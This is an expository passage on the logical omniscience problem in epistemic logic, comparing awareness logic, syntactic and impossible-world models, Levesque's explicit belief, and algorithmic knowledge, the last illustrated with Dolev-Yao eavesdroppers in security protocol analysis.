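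An agent that meets all four assumptions is therefore never unaware of anything. It helps little to replace necessitation with the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows. If such an agent knew any event, it would also know the event that contains every state, and the contradiction would return. An agent that is unaware of even one thing must then know nothing. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) therefore states the result as a choice between full awareness and full unawareness.

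The argument fails at step 4 in Fagin and Halpern's logic. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of asbestos" may be true at every point, but an agent without the concept of asbestos is not aware of this sentence and so does not explicitly know it. A state space cannot make this distinction, because it represents the sentence about asbestos and "it is raining or it is not" as the same event.

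In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) showed how to model unawareness without using sentences. They use many state spaces instead of one, ordered by how rich their vocabulary is. With two basic propositions there are four spaces: one whose states fix the truth value of both propositions, one for each proposition alone, and one whose states fix neither. An agent that lacks a concept reasons in a poorer space, whose states are described without that concept. Their model keeps strong laws of knowledge and satisfies all the requirements on unawareness that economists had proposed by then.

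Other authors have tried to stay closer to the original framework. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the negative conclusion by slightly weakening one of the key axioms behind it, and Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, defends a possible-worlds model of explicit belief against that conclusion. Standard awareness logic also cannot express a cautious investor's suspicion that she has failed to think of something she cannot name. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, therefore extended it to let an agent know that there are facts of which it is unaware.

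All this work concerns concepts an agent lacks. Kubono and Tojo note that, in later studies of the model with many spaces, explicit knowledge again equals implicit knowledge plus awareness. An agent with the vocabulary of arithmetic would know the factors of its stored number in that model too.

### Unnoticed steps in a proof

Kubono and Tojo argue that Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge is too generous even for an agent with a limited vocabulary. Under this definition, an agent that implicitly knows *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*", and is aware of *ψ*, explicitly knows *ψ* even if it is not aware of *φ*. The agent can therefore explicitly know the conclusion of an argument whose premises it has never considered.

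Their example is a geometry exam question about whether angle *x* in a diagram is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof uses three facts: two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them add up to 60 degrees, and angles opposite equal sides are equal. So each of the two angles, one of which is *x*, is 30 degrees. The 60-degree sum comes from the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it.

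Both students have learned all the theorems, so they implicitly know the theorems and the answer. Student *a* has every theorem in mind. Student *b* does not think of the exterior-angle theorem, never reaches the sum of 60 degrees, and gets stuck. But *b* has read the question and is therefore aware of the sentence "*x* is 30 degrees". Since *b* also implicitly knows that sentence, *b* explicitly knows the answer under Fagin and Halpern's definition.

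The revised definition changes which worlds count as alternatives for explicit knowledge. Kubono and Tojo call two worlds indistinguishable by awareness if the agent has the same awareness set in both and every basic proposition in that set has the same truth value in both. They then form chains of worlds, where each world is connected to the next by either this relation or the ordinary one used to define *K*. An agent explicitly knows *φ* if it is aware of *φ* and *φ* is true in every world that such a chain can reach.

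Three worlds are enough for the exam. The two sides are equal in all of them, and the theorem about equal sides holds in all of them:

| World | Do the two angles add up to 60 degrees? | Is *x* 30 degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | yes | yes |
| *v* | no | yes |
| *u* | no | no |

By the ordinary relation, neither student can tell *v* from *u*, but both can tell *w* from the other two, so both implicitly know the answer in *w*. But *w* and *v* differ only in the sum of the angles, and *b* is unaware of that sum, so *b* cannot distinguish them by awareness. A chain therefore leads *b* from *w* to *v* and on to *u*, where *x* is not 30 degrees, so *b* does not explicitly know the answer. Student *a* is aware of the sum, so no chain leads *a* out of *w*, and *a* explicitly knows that *x* is 30 degrees.

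This works better when an agent overlooks a premise, but it still depends on which worlds the modeller chooses. If *v* were removed from the model, no chain would lead from *w* to *u*, and *b* would again explicitly know the answer, even though *b*'s reasoning had not changed.

Under the new definition, explicit knowledge always implies implicit knowledge and awareness, but an agent can now have both without having explicit knowledge. Kubono and Tojo prove that their logic can express everything Fagin and Halpern's can (in the version where awareness is a vocabulary) and more, and give a complete set of axioms for it. Two of its laws matter for computation. If an agent is aware of a sentence, it still explicitly knows that sentence whenever the sentence is valid or follows logically from the agent's explicit knowledge. If the agent is aware of all the basic propositions, its explicit and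 implicit knowledge coincide.

A machine with a full vocabulary therefore still explicitly knows the factors of the number it stores. Kubono and Tojo do not intend their definition for such cases. They write that their notion of awareness is not meant to capture the limit faced by a chess player who knows all the rules but cannot find an available checkmate because there are too many lines of play to search.

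## What do lists of sentences and impossible worlds add?

Awareness logic filters implicit knowledge without redefining it, so an agent with a full vocabulary still explicitly knows everything its local state determines. Two older approaches redefine knowledge. One replaces possible worlds with a list of the sentences the agent knows. The other keeps the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible, but allows the laws of logic to fail in some of those worlds.

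### Knowledge as a list

In a syntactic structure, the modeller attaches a set of sentences to each world, and the agent knows *φ* at a world exactly when *φ* is in the set there. Suppose the set for the vaccine store's computer contains only "the room was above freezing overnight" and "if the room was above freezing overnight, the vaccine is useless". The computer knows these two sentences and no others, not even their conjunction, so all three laws of omniscience fail. Similarly, a machine that stores a 617-digit number does not know the number's factors unless the modeller puts a sentence stating them in the set.

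The modeller can restore particular laws by restricting the list. Jago (2006) points out in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that if the list contains only truths, everything the agent knows is true, and if it contains "I know *φ*" whenever it contains *φ*, the agent knows what it knows. But the modeller has to add each law by hand. Fagin and colleagues therefore regard lists as a way to represent knowledge, not to model it. Halpern and Pucella add that the modeller must know everything the agent knows before building the model. A list has the same weakness as an arbitrary awareness set unless something generates it, such as the inference rules in Konolige's approach.

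### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka's 1962 work popularised the possible-worlds account, but he later took logical omniscience seriously as an objection to it. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted 1989), he called it obviously mistaken to assume that people know every consequence of what they know. In Jago's reconstruction, Hintikka kept the standard definition of knowledge but gave up logicians' usual, unstated assumption that every world an agent's knowledge leaves open is logically possible. People who cannot follow every consequence of their knowledge may have to take seriously some options that look possible but contain hidden contradictions.

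The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of impossible worlds, including "ways things could not have been" and "worlds where the laws of logic fail". Models of knowledge can use a simple formal version that Veikko Rantala developed in 1982. The modeller attaches a set of sentences to each impossible world, and exactly those sentences are true there. The set may contain both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", or neither. Possible worlds work as before, and a sentence is still valid if it is true at every one of them. But an agent does not know a valid sentence if it is missing from even one world the agent considers possible.

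Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions were well hidden, and he found them in Rantala's earlier urn models. These models treat the evaluation of a sentence as a series of draws from an urn that contains all the individuals in the world. Normally every individual is available at every draw, but in a changing urn some may disappear between draws.

Suppose Ann knows herself and Bob, and Bob knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is then false, because Bob knows only himself and he does not know Ann. Checking the sentence takes three draws from the urn, one for each "everyone" or "someone". If Ann disappears from the urn before the third draw, no one can draw her as the counterexample, and the sentence comes out true. The urn behaves normally for sentences that need at most two draws, so an agent who can think only two draws ahead cannot detect the disappearance.

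Jago raises two problems for this proposal. The number of draws is a poor measure of skill, because a mathematician who proves one theorem that needs many draws does not automatically learn every other consequence of similar depth. The proposal also still implies that agents know every consequence that follows by propositional logic, which involves no draws. This brings back the factoring problem. For numbers of a fixed length, the rules of multiplication amount to a finite set of conditions on binary digits, so a machine that knows these conditions and its stored number would know the digits of both prime factors.

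### Levesque's explicit belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) aims for an account of belief that suits the stores of facts in AI systems and that computers can use efficiently. It replaces worlds with situations, in which a basic proposition may be true, false, both or neither. Whether *p* is true therefore doesn't determine whether "not *p*" is true, but "and" and "or" work as usual. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

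Suppose an AI system believes *α*, and an engineer wants to know whether it must also believe *β*. This is easy to determine if both sentences are in conjunctive normal form. A literal is a basic proposition or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a sentence in this form is a set of clauses joined by "and". Belief in *α* guarantees belief in *β* exactly when every clause of *β* contains all the literals of some clause of *α*:

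1. If a clause of *β* contains a whole clause of *α*, then any situation that makes the clause of *α* true also makes the clause of *β* true. If this holds for every clause of *β*, then *β* is true wherever *α* is.
2. Suppose instead that some clause *c* of *β* contains no whole clause of *α*. Take the situation in which the true literals are exactly those that do not occur in *c*. Every clause of *α* has a literal outside *c*, so *α* is true in this situation, but *c* is not. An agent that considers only this situation possible believes *α* without believing *β*.

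A program can therefore compare each clause of *β* with each clause of *α*, in time roughly proportional to the product of the two sentences' lengths. In ordinary logic, a polynomial-time method for the corresponding question would imply P = NP. But the speed depends on the sentences' form, and rewriting a sentence in conjunctive normal form can make it exponentially longer.

The drawback is that the agent cannot chain beliefs together. The facts about the vaccine have the form *p* and "not *p* or *q*", and neither clause is contained in the single-literal clause *q*. The computer need not believe *q*, because it may consider possible a situation in which *p* is both true and false and *q* is not true. It need not believe "*p* or not *p*" either.

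If an engineer writes the rules of multiplication as clauses about binary digits, the computer believes that a factor has a given digit only if that digit is already a clause by itself. This correctly implies that the computer can't work out the factors of a 617-digit number, but it also implies that the computer can't work out that 15 is 3 × 5.

Some omniscience also remains in models of this kind. Jago shows that an agent that knows *p* and "*p* implies *q*" must know "*q*, or else *p* and not *p*". Most people who accepted that sentence would immediately conclude *q*, so he sees no more reason to accept this law than the original one, which says that the agent must know *q*. The agent also knows every sentence formed by adding an even number of "not"s to something it knows, even if they outnumber the electrons in the universe. According to *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with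 Disjunctive Information*, logics of belief have nonetheless proved fruitful, because they let designers specify what a system's beliefs must be like as a whole instead of listing the inferences it must draw.

### Why the approaches can describe the same agents

Halpern and Pucella compared four approaches: lists, awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows *φ* if its algorithm answers "Yes" to *φ*. They began with a result from earlier work by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin and colleagues. Take any finite set *F* of sentences and any consistent description of the facts. Each approach has a model in which the facts are as described and the agent knows exactly the sentences in *F*. One ordinary world is enough in every case:

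- With a list, the modeller attaches *F* to the world.
- With algorithmic knowledge, the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to the sentences in *F* and to nothing else.
- With awareness, the awareness set is *F* and the agent considers no world possible. It then implicitly knows every sentence, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows explicitly.
- With impossible worlds, the agent considers just one world possible. It is an impossible one, and the sentences true there are those in *F*.

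The last two constructions need an agent that considers no possible world, because *F* may contain both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", which cannot both be true in a possible world.

So no law of knowledge holds in general. If *F* is empty, the agent knows no valid sentences. If *F* contains only *φ*, the agent knows *φ* but does not know that it knows it. Halpern and Pucella proved that the only valid sentences are those of propositional logic, with "the agent knows *φ*" treated as one more basic proposition. Because the framework can describe any agent in this way, a modeller has to add restrictions before using it to predict anything about a particular agent.

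A few laws hold again in the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches if the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. The agent then cannot know sentences that contradict each other. If it must consider the actual world possible, everything it knows is true. Halpern and Pucella proved that this is the only law that the requirement adds to propositional logic.

The two approaches differ if the agent must consider some possible world but not necessarily the actual one. An agent that knows that it knows *φ* then also knows *φ* in the impossible-worlds approach, but it may not in the awareness approach, because *φ* may be in its awareness set at the worlds it considers possible but not at the actual one.

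### Probabilities that do not add up

The difference is larger when agents have degrees of confidence. In the standard treatment, the modeller distributes a total probability of 1 over the worlds the agent considers possible, and a sentence's probability is the total for the worlds where it is true. The agent must therefore consider at least one world possible, so the modeller can't use the awareness construction with no worlds.

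In an awareness structure, every world obeys logic, so equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds and have the same probability. For the same reason, the probabilities of *φ* and "not *φ*" add to 1. The awareness set can prevent the agent from knowing these facts about its probabilities, but it does not change the probabilities. Halpern and Pucella consider this harmless if the numbers represent objective chances, but not if they represent the agent's own opinion, since an agent may fail to notice that two sentences are equivalent.

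With impossible worlds, the probabilities of sentences can break the usual rules, even though the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to a world where only *φ* is true, 0.3 to a world where only "not *φ*" is true, and 0.2 to an impossible world where both are true. Then *φ* has probability 0.7 and "not *φ*" has probability 0.5, for a total of 1.2. If neither sentence is true at the third world, the total is 0.8. The only general restriction on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

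If the machine that stores a product of two secret primes assigns probability only to possible worlds that contain its actual number, the probability that the smaller prime's hundredth binary digit is 1 must be 0 or 1. An agent that cannot factor the number might reasonably assign one half. Impossible worlds allow this, and the modeller can still make the probabilities of the digit's two values add up to 1 by using only worlds where the digit has exactly one value.

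### Alice and the prime number

Halpern and Pucella use an example to compare the approaches in practice. Alice does not know whether a number *n* is prime, and in fact it is. In the standard model, however, she counts as knowing that *n* is prime, because it is prime in every possible world.

| Approach | How the modeller describes Alice | What the description leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|
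| List | Neither "*n* is prime" nor its negation is on her list | It does not show that she regards both answers as open |
| Awareness | *n* is prime at the one world she considers possible, but she is not aware of that sentence | She fails to know it without considering it possible that *n* is composite |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her algorithm answers "?" | "Knows" now means "knows by this particular test" |
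| Impossible worlds | She considers two worlds possible, one where *n* is prime and one where it is composite | The modeller has to say what the impossible world is like |

Impossible worlds fit Alice's state of mind best, since she is undecided between two options. The modeller can also make "Alice does not know that *n* is prime" true at both worlds, so that she knows she does not know. She can know this sentence in the awareness model too, but Halpern and Pucella would take this to mean that she knows she cannot compute the answer.

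They trace failures of omniscience to three sources: missing concepts, limited computation and a mistaken model of the situation. For missing concepts, they recommend awareness based on vocabulary. Similarly, in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logics of ignorance, an agent counts as ignorant about a sentence if it does not grasp the sentence's topic.

Halpern and Pucella favour algorithmic knowledge for modelling limited computation if the modeller knows which algorithm the agent uses. Sometimes the algorithm is unknown or irrelevant. For example, Alice may care only whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice can then use an awareness structure in which Eve is aware of the message's content in some worlds but not in others, and assign a probability to each group of worlds.

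An agent has a mistaken model if it treats something impossible as possible, as Alice does with one of her two worlds. The sources can overlap, since limited computation may cause the mistake.

### Which impossible worlds should a model contain?

The main objection to impossible worlds is that the approach does not specify which ones to include. Halpern and Pucella observe that philosophers have written much about what impossible worlds are, but few people have asked how to construct them, even for an example as simple as Alice's.

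They propose that the modeller describe the situation loosely, include every world that fits the description, and then apply a simple test to remove those that are clearly impossible. If Alice cares about ten numbers, the loose description allows any combination of them to be prime. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, only one of which is possible. A simple test could show that 3 is prime, but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. With more resources, the test would remove more worlds.

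This recipe produces sensible models, but the modeller must find out what Alice can compute before choosing the test, just as they must before choosing an awareness set.

Jago's criticism is more fundamental. He argues that to remove the last traces of omniscience, a modeller needs what the philosopher Graham Priest calls open worlds, which need not obey any rule of inference. Any set of sentences then describes some world. The modeller can therefore collect the sentences that are true at every world the agent considers possible, and replace those worlds with a single open world where exactly these sentences are true, without changing what the agent knows. The modeller can then drop the world and keep only the set of sentences, which is the simpler list approach.

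In reply to his own criticism, Jago suggests that models with many worlds can also represent what an agent considers possible, which a list of known sentences does not. The examples of Alice and the hundredth digit support this reply. If a modeller merges Alice's two worlds into one, her list of known sentences stays the same, but the model no longer shows that she is divided between two answers or how confident she is in each.

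Models with completely unrestricted worlds describe agents too incompetent to draw any conclusion, while ordinary agents usually draw the obvious ones. A model of a competent but limited agent seems to need worlds that are subtly but not blatantly impossible. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could reason about subtle impossibilities but did not understand how to separate them from blatant ones.

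Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proved that one natural way to separate them fails. He calls a world blatantly impossible if at most one step of reasoning from the sentences true there leads to an explicit contradiction, and complete if, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true there. His theorem is that every complete world that violates propositional logic is blatantly impossible. The proof uses "not" and "implies", from which one can define the other connectives:

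1. Suppose a complete world never contains both a sentence and its negation, and contains "*A* implies *B*" exactly when it lacks *A* or contains *B*. Its sentences then follow the ordinary truth tables, so they are consistent.
2. An inconsistent complete world must therefore break one of these two conditions. If it contains both a sentence and its negation, the contradiction is already explicit.
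3. If it breaks the condition on "implies", it may contain *A*, "*A* implies *B*" and "not *B*". One step gives *B*, which contradicts "not *B*".
4. Otherwise it contains "not (*A* implies *B*)" together with "not *A*" or *B*. One step from the first sentence gives both *A* and "not *B*", and one of these contradicts the other sentence.

For example, a wrong answer to a long multiplication can look plausible by itself, but a complete world also contains every line of the working, and at least one of those lines must be visibly wrong.

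Bjerring concludes that the most promising option is to use incomplete worlds, where some sentences are neither true nor false. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) ranks incomplete worlds by the size of the smallest proof that each is contradictory, and counts a world as more plausible the larger that proof is. An agent considers only sufficiently plausible worlds possible, but there is no sharp cut-off, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. On this view, agents do miss some trivial consequences of what they know, but it is never definitely true of a particular trivial consequence that an agent has missed it.

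This explains why it is hard to say where a competent person's knowledge ends, but proof size is an imperfect measure of what an agent can work out. Suppose the smaller prime factor of a 617-digit number has a 1 as its hundredth binary digit, and a world represents the number as having no factor, except possibly itself, with a 1 in that place. Multiplying the two primes refutes this almost instantly, but an agent that doesn't have the primes has no feasible way to find the refutation.

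Bjerring and Skipper argue in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that the difficulty does not come from worlds, because any fixed set of beliefs that includes all the trivial consequences of its members also includes the distant ones. If an agent believes every consequence one step away from its beliefs, it also believes everything one step away from those, and so on to the end of any proof.

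Bjerring and Skipper therefore distinguish what an agent believes from what it can infer within a given number of steps. A competent agent may not yet believe an obvious consequence of its beliefs, but when someone asks about it, the agent infers it and moves to a new state that includes it. They leave the inference rules and the number of steps open, so a modeller can choose them to suit the agent, whether a first-year student or a theorem-proving program.

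## What is algorithmic knowledge?

An awareness set or a list of sentences records what an agent can work out, but the modeller has to determine this outside the model. In 1994 Halpern and colleagues proposed including the computation in the model. Each agent has a knowledge algorithm, which is a procedure for working out what it knows, and the agent explicitly knows the sentences for which this algorithm outputs "Yes".

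Formally, they split an agent's local state into a pair (*A*, *d*). *A* is the algorithm, and *d* is the agent's local data, meaning everything else in the state. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data as input, and it must always stop with one of three answers:

- "Yes" means that the agent implicitly knows the sentence.
- "No" means that the agent does not implicitly know it.
- "?" means that the algorithm could not determine whether the agent does.

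With *X* for "the agent algorithmically knows", the definition is:

*Xφ* is true at a point exactly when *A*(*φ*, *d*) = "Yes", where (*A*, *d*) is the agent's local state at that point.

A correct "No" means that the machine's state does not establish that the sentence is true, though it may be. In the cold store described earlier, the sensor can read "warm" whether the room is above or below freezing. If someone then asks the sensor's algorithm whether the room is above freezing, the correct answer is "No", even if the room is above freezing.

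The answer "?" reflects a limit of the algorithm. For example, the machine that stores a 617-digit product of two secret primes may be asked whether it knows the sentence "the smaller prime's hundredth binary digit is 1". If the digit is 1, the machine implicitly knows the sentence, so "No" would be wrong. A machine that can't compute the digit should therefore answer "?".

The answers "No" and "?" both count as a lack of algorithmic knowledge, because the algorithm has not established that the agent knows the sentence. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that the logic therefore cannot distinguish them, although it could be extended to do so.

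None of the laws of logical omniscience holds for *X* in general. An algorithm may return "Yes" for *φ* and for "*φ* implies *ψ*" but "?" for *ψ*, and it may return "?" for a valid sentence.

### Why the algorithm is part of the state

Halpern and colleagues treat the algorithm that an agent actually uses at a point as part of its local state there, because having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. An agent doesn't explicitly know a fact just because some algorithm it could run gives the right answer. Suppose one program answers "Yes" to every question and another always answers "No". Any computer can run both, and one of them is right about the hundredth digit, but that doesn't help a machine that can't tell which one to use.

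An agent may use different algorithms at different points, for example because a message has taught it a better method. This lets a modeller reintroduce the two trivial programs. Suppose a machine stores the text of a program. If the stored program eventually halts, the modeller gives the machine an algorithm that answers "Yes" to "the stored program halts". Otherwise, the modeller gives it one that answers "No" to that sentence. Both algorithms answer "?" to everything else.

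Every definite answer in this model is correct, and together the answers determine which programs halt. But no one could build a machine that always installs the right one of the two algorithms, because that machine would solve the halting problem. The definition of *X* still allows this model because it does not restrict how an algorithm gets into the state.

Halpern and Pucella therefore require anyone who uses algorithmic knowledge to explain where the algorithm comes from. In much of their work, they give each agent a single algorithm for all points. This rules out a program that always answers "Yes" when asked whether the stored program halts, because it would be wrong at every point where the stored program runs forever.

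### Soundness and completeness

The definition of *X* does not require the algorithm's answers to be right. If an agent's algorithm always answers "Yes", the agent algorithmically knows every sentence, including contradictions. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that *X* by itself is therefore a kind of belief. They consider this reasonable because real agents make mistakes, and a database that gives a wrong answer may correct it when new information arrives.

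Two further conditions connect *X* to implicit knowledge. An algorithm is sound if, for every sentence *φ* and at every point where the agent uses the algorithm, the answer "Yes" implies that *Kφ* is true and the answer "No" implies that *Kφ* is false. An algorithm is complete if it never answers "?" at such points. Three results follow:

1. With a sound algorithm, *Xφ* implies *Kφ*. If *Xφ* is true, the algorithm answers "Yes", so *Kφ* is true by soundness. Since whatever an agent implicitly knows is true, *φ* is true as well.
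2. With a sound and complete algorithm, *Kφ* also implies *Xφ*. Suppose *Kφ* is true. By completeness the algorithm answers "Yes" or "No", and by soundness it can't answer "No". It therefore answers "Yes", so *X* and *K* coincide.
3. With any algorithm, *Xφ* implies *KXφ*, so agents implicitly know what they algorithmically know. The answer depends only on the sentence, the algorithm and the data. At every point that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, it has the same algorithm and the same data, so it gets the same answer. By the same reasoning, an agent that does not algorithmically know *φ* implicitly knows that it does not.

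An agent need not algorithmically know that it algorithmically knows *φ*, because its algorithm may answer "?" when given *Xφ*. The third result also depends on the algorithm using only the local state. Halpern and Pucella later allowed algorithms to consult the state of the whole system, so that a robot's algorithm could measure the distance to a wall with a sensor. The algorithm may then give different answers at points where the robot's local state is the same, so *Xφ* no longer guarantees *KXφ*.

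Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. Halpern and colleagues associate soundness with rationality, because a rational agent would not want to act on incorrect information. They associate completeness with expertise, because an expert's algorithm answers "?" less often.

Few applications need an algorithm that is complete for every sentence. The authors therefore also define completeness for chosen sets of sentences and local data, which requires a definite answer only for the sentences and data in those sets. Fagin and colleagues give the example of processors that must all decide on the same value, 0 or 1, at the same moment. Their program tests whether the processor knows one of two facts, and does so only before the processor has decided. An algorithm that is sound and complete for those two facts in those states is enough to run the program.

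Some earlier approaches are special cases of algorithmic knowledge. In Konolige's approach, the agent's basic sentences are its data, and its inference rules determine its algorithm. Knowledge algorithms must always stop, so this approach is a special case only if a program can always determine whether the rules lead from the basic sentences to a given sentence.

Levesque's comparison of clauses gives an algorithm that is fast and sound but incomplete. It returns "Yes" if the comparison succeeds and "?" if it fails. The vaccine store's computer, for example, returns "?" for "the vaccine is useless".

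Awareness is a special case too. Suppose an agent counts as aware of *φ* exactly when its algorithm answers "Yes" or "No" to *φ*. If the algorithm is sound, algorithmic knowledge is then the same as implicit knowledge plus awareness, which is Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge:

- If *Xφ* is true, the answer is "Yes". The agent is therefore aware of *φ*, and by soundness it implicitly knows *φ*.
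- If the agent is aware of *φ* and implicitly knows it, the answer is "Yes" or "No". Soundness excludes "No", so *Xφ* is true.

The agent's algorithm and data now determine the awareness set. The set can contain a formula without containing all of its subformulas, so the agent's knowledge need not become closed under implication again.

An agent can have a sound and complete algorithm without being a powerful reasoner. Fagin and colleagues describe an agent, Alice, whose information leaves only three possible worlds. She checks whether she knows a sentence by evaluating it in each world. She therefore explicitly knows every valid sentence, but she cannot tell which of the sentences she knows are valid, so she has not solved a hard logical problem.

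This method takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the sentence, so it is impractical when the model is very large. For example, when processors must agree at the same moment, the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of processors.

### Data and skill

Splitting the local state in two separates what an agent has been told from what it can do with that information. Halpern and colleagues compare this to the distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something, and illustrate it with blackjack. The odds are against a naive player, who considers only the cards on show and uses a simple rule to decide whether to draw another, but they favour a sufficiently skilled card counter, who also remembers cards from earlier rounds.

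Fagin and colleagues describe one method, the ten-count system. The player tracks how many "tens" (tens, jacks, queens and kings) and how many other cards remain in the deck, and bases each decision on the ratio of other cards to tens. A full deck has 16 tens and 36 other cards, a ratio of 2.25. Suppose 4 tens and 16 other cards have been shown. The remaining 12 tens and 20 other cards give a ratio of about 1.67.

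Compare three players at this table:

| Player | Data | Algorithm | Implicitly knows the ratio? | Algorithmically knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | the cards now on show | simple rule | no | no |
| Beginner with a perfect memory | every card shown so far | simple rule | yes | no |
| Card counter | every card shown so far | ten-count | yes | yes |

A better memory gives the beginner more implicit knowledge, but their play doesn't improve until they learn how to use that knowledge. In the standard model, which has only *K*, the last two players know the same things about the deck.

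Modellers have some freedom to decide what counts as data. For example, a cryptographic key can be stored as data that a general decryption program reads, or it can be written into the program itself. The local state contains the same information either way, and both programs give the same answers, so the choice need not change what the agent knows in either sense.

The choice can still make an analysis clearer. Suppose Alice sends an encrypted message and worries about an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice may be sure that Eve has the encrypted text but unsure whether Eve has a method for decrypting it. A model can represent this doubt by including points where Eve has the same data but different algorithms.

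### Rounds and machine steps

This framework has two measures of time. The times 0, 1, 2 and so on in a run divide a system's history into rounds, and the modeller decides how much activity fits into one round. An algorithm's running time is the number of machine instructions it executes. Under the definition of *X*, an algorithm produces its answer within the current round, however many instructions it executes.

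Taken literally, this would bring back much of the original problem. A program that tries every possible divisor will eventually factor any number, so a machine with this program as its knowledge algorithm would algorithmically know the factors of its 617-digit number immediately.

Halpern and colleagues therefore tell modellers to use only algorithms that can finish within a round, and to spread longer computations over several states. For example, a round might be long enough for a polynomial number of instructions.

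Suppose the machine that stores 8051, which is 83 × 97, divides it by one prime per round, in increasing order, and records each result in its data. Its knowledge algorithm only looks up the record. When asked whether 83 is the smallest prime factor, the algorithm answers "?" until the machine has done the 23rd division, and "Yes" from then on. The machine implicitly knows the answer throughout. With a 617-digit product of two primes of similar size, the same method would take roughly 10³⁰⁵ rounds.

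The step logics of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, in which an agent reasons one step at a time, fit the framework in the same way. The agent's data are the sentences it has deduced so far, and its algorithm checks whether a given sentence is among them.

The definition of *X* sets no limit on time or memory, so *X* reflects limits on computation only if the modeller imposes them through the choice of algorithms and the length of a round.

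### An eavesdropper with a fixed set of abilities

Algorithmic knowledge has been most useful where the modeller can specify exactly what an agent can compute, as in the analysis of security protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages safely. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker that has since become standard in this analysis. A Dolev-Yao attacker can split a message into its parts, decrypt a part only if it has the key, and build new messages from what it has.

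Halpern and Pucella express an attacker's abilities as a knowledge algorithm. They count an attacker as having a message *m* if *m* is part of something the attacker has intercepted, even if the attacker cannot decrypt it. An attacker who intercepts an encrypted message therefore implicitly knows that it has the contents. To describe confidentiality, they instead require that the attacker does not algorithmically know that it has *m*.

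For an attacker that only listens, the algorithm for the sentence "I have *m*" works as follows:

1. If *m* is one of the keys the attacker started with, answer "Yes".
2. Otherwise, go through the intercepted messages, split them where possible, open every encryption for which a decryption key is available, and add any keys found inside to the collection. Repeat until a pass finds no new keys.
3. Use the full collection of keys to take the messages apart again. If *m* is among the parts, answer "Yes". If it is not, answer "?".

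Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, gives an example with two pairs of keys. Anything encrypted with *e*₁ can be opened only with *d*₁, and anything encrypted with *e*₂ only with *d*₂. Suppose *m* is the code for a door, and Eve, who starts without either decryption key, intercepts two messages:

- *m* encrypted with *e*₁
- *d*₁ encrypted with *e*₂

Eve's algorithm cannot open either message, so it finds no keys and answers "?". Then someone sends *d*₂ unencrypted. On its first pass through the messages, the algorithm now finds *d*₂. On the second pass, it uses *d*₂ to open the message that contains *d*₁, and on the third it finds no new keys. It then uses *d*₁ to open the message that contains the door code, and answers "Yes".

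| Messages Eve has intercepted | Does she implicitly know that she has *m*? | Does she algorithmically know it? |
|---|---|---|
| the two encrypted messages | yes | no |
| the two encrypted messages and *d*₂ | yes | yes |

Halpern and Pucella proved that the algorithm answers "Yes" exactly when the Dolev-Yao rules allow the attacker to extract *m*, and that in those cases the attacker has *m*.

Security requirements often need both kinds of knowledge. In Pucella's example, one agent, say Alice, implicitly knows that the attacker does not algorithmically know the secret. Alice's knowledge is expressed with *K* because the secret should be safe in every run that fits her information, and the attacker's with *X* because the danger depends on what the attacker can extract.

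With algorithmic knowledge, an analyst can model a different attacker just by replacing the attacker's algorithm. In many other security logics, the attacker's abilities are part of what the formulas mean, so modeling a different attacker requires a different logic.

### When the algorithm is too weak

A claim that an attacker does not algorithmically know a secret is only as reliable as the algorithm used to model the attacker. Halpern and Pucella show this with a deliberately insecure protocol they call Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends its secret key one bit at a time.

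Suppose the key is 1011. After Eve has seen three bits, the key could be 1010 or 1011. After the fourth bit, the key is 1011 in every run of the protocol that fits what she has seen, so she implicitly knows it. But the Dolev-Yao algorithm finds only four one-bit messages, none of which contains the key. It returns "?" however long Eve listens, and an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the key is safe.

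An obvious fix, letting the attacker join bits together to make keys, makes the attacker far too strong. After receiving a 1 and a 0, it could construct all sixteen four-bit keys and decrypt any message encrypted with one of them, even if the agent never sent the rest of its key.

The Dolev-Yao attacker does not know that, under the protocol, these particular bits, in this order, form the key. Halpern and Pucella therefore add a test to the algorithm. If the Dolev-Yao procedure does not answer "Yes", the algorithm checks whether the bits recorded so far make up the whole key, and answers "Yes" if they do.

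Implicit knowledge is useful as a warning that the algorithm may be weaker than a real attacker. If an attacker implicitly knows a secret but the algorithm answers "?", the analyst has to decide whether a real attacker would also fail to work it out. Failure is plausible for a message under strong encryption, but not in Duck-Duck-Goose, where the attacker only has to write down the bits.

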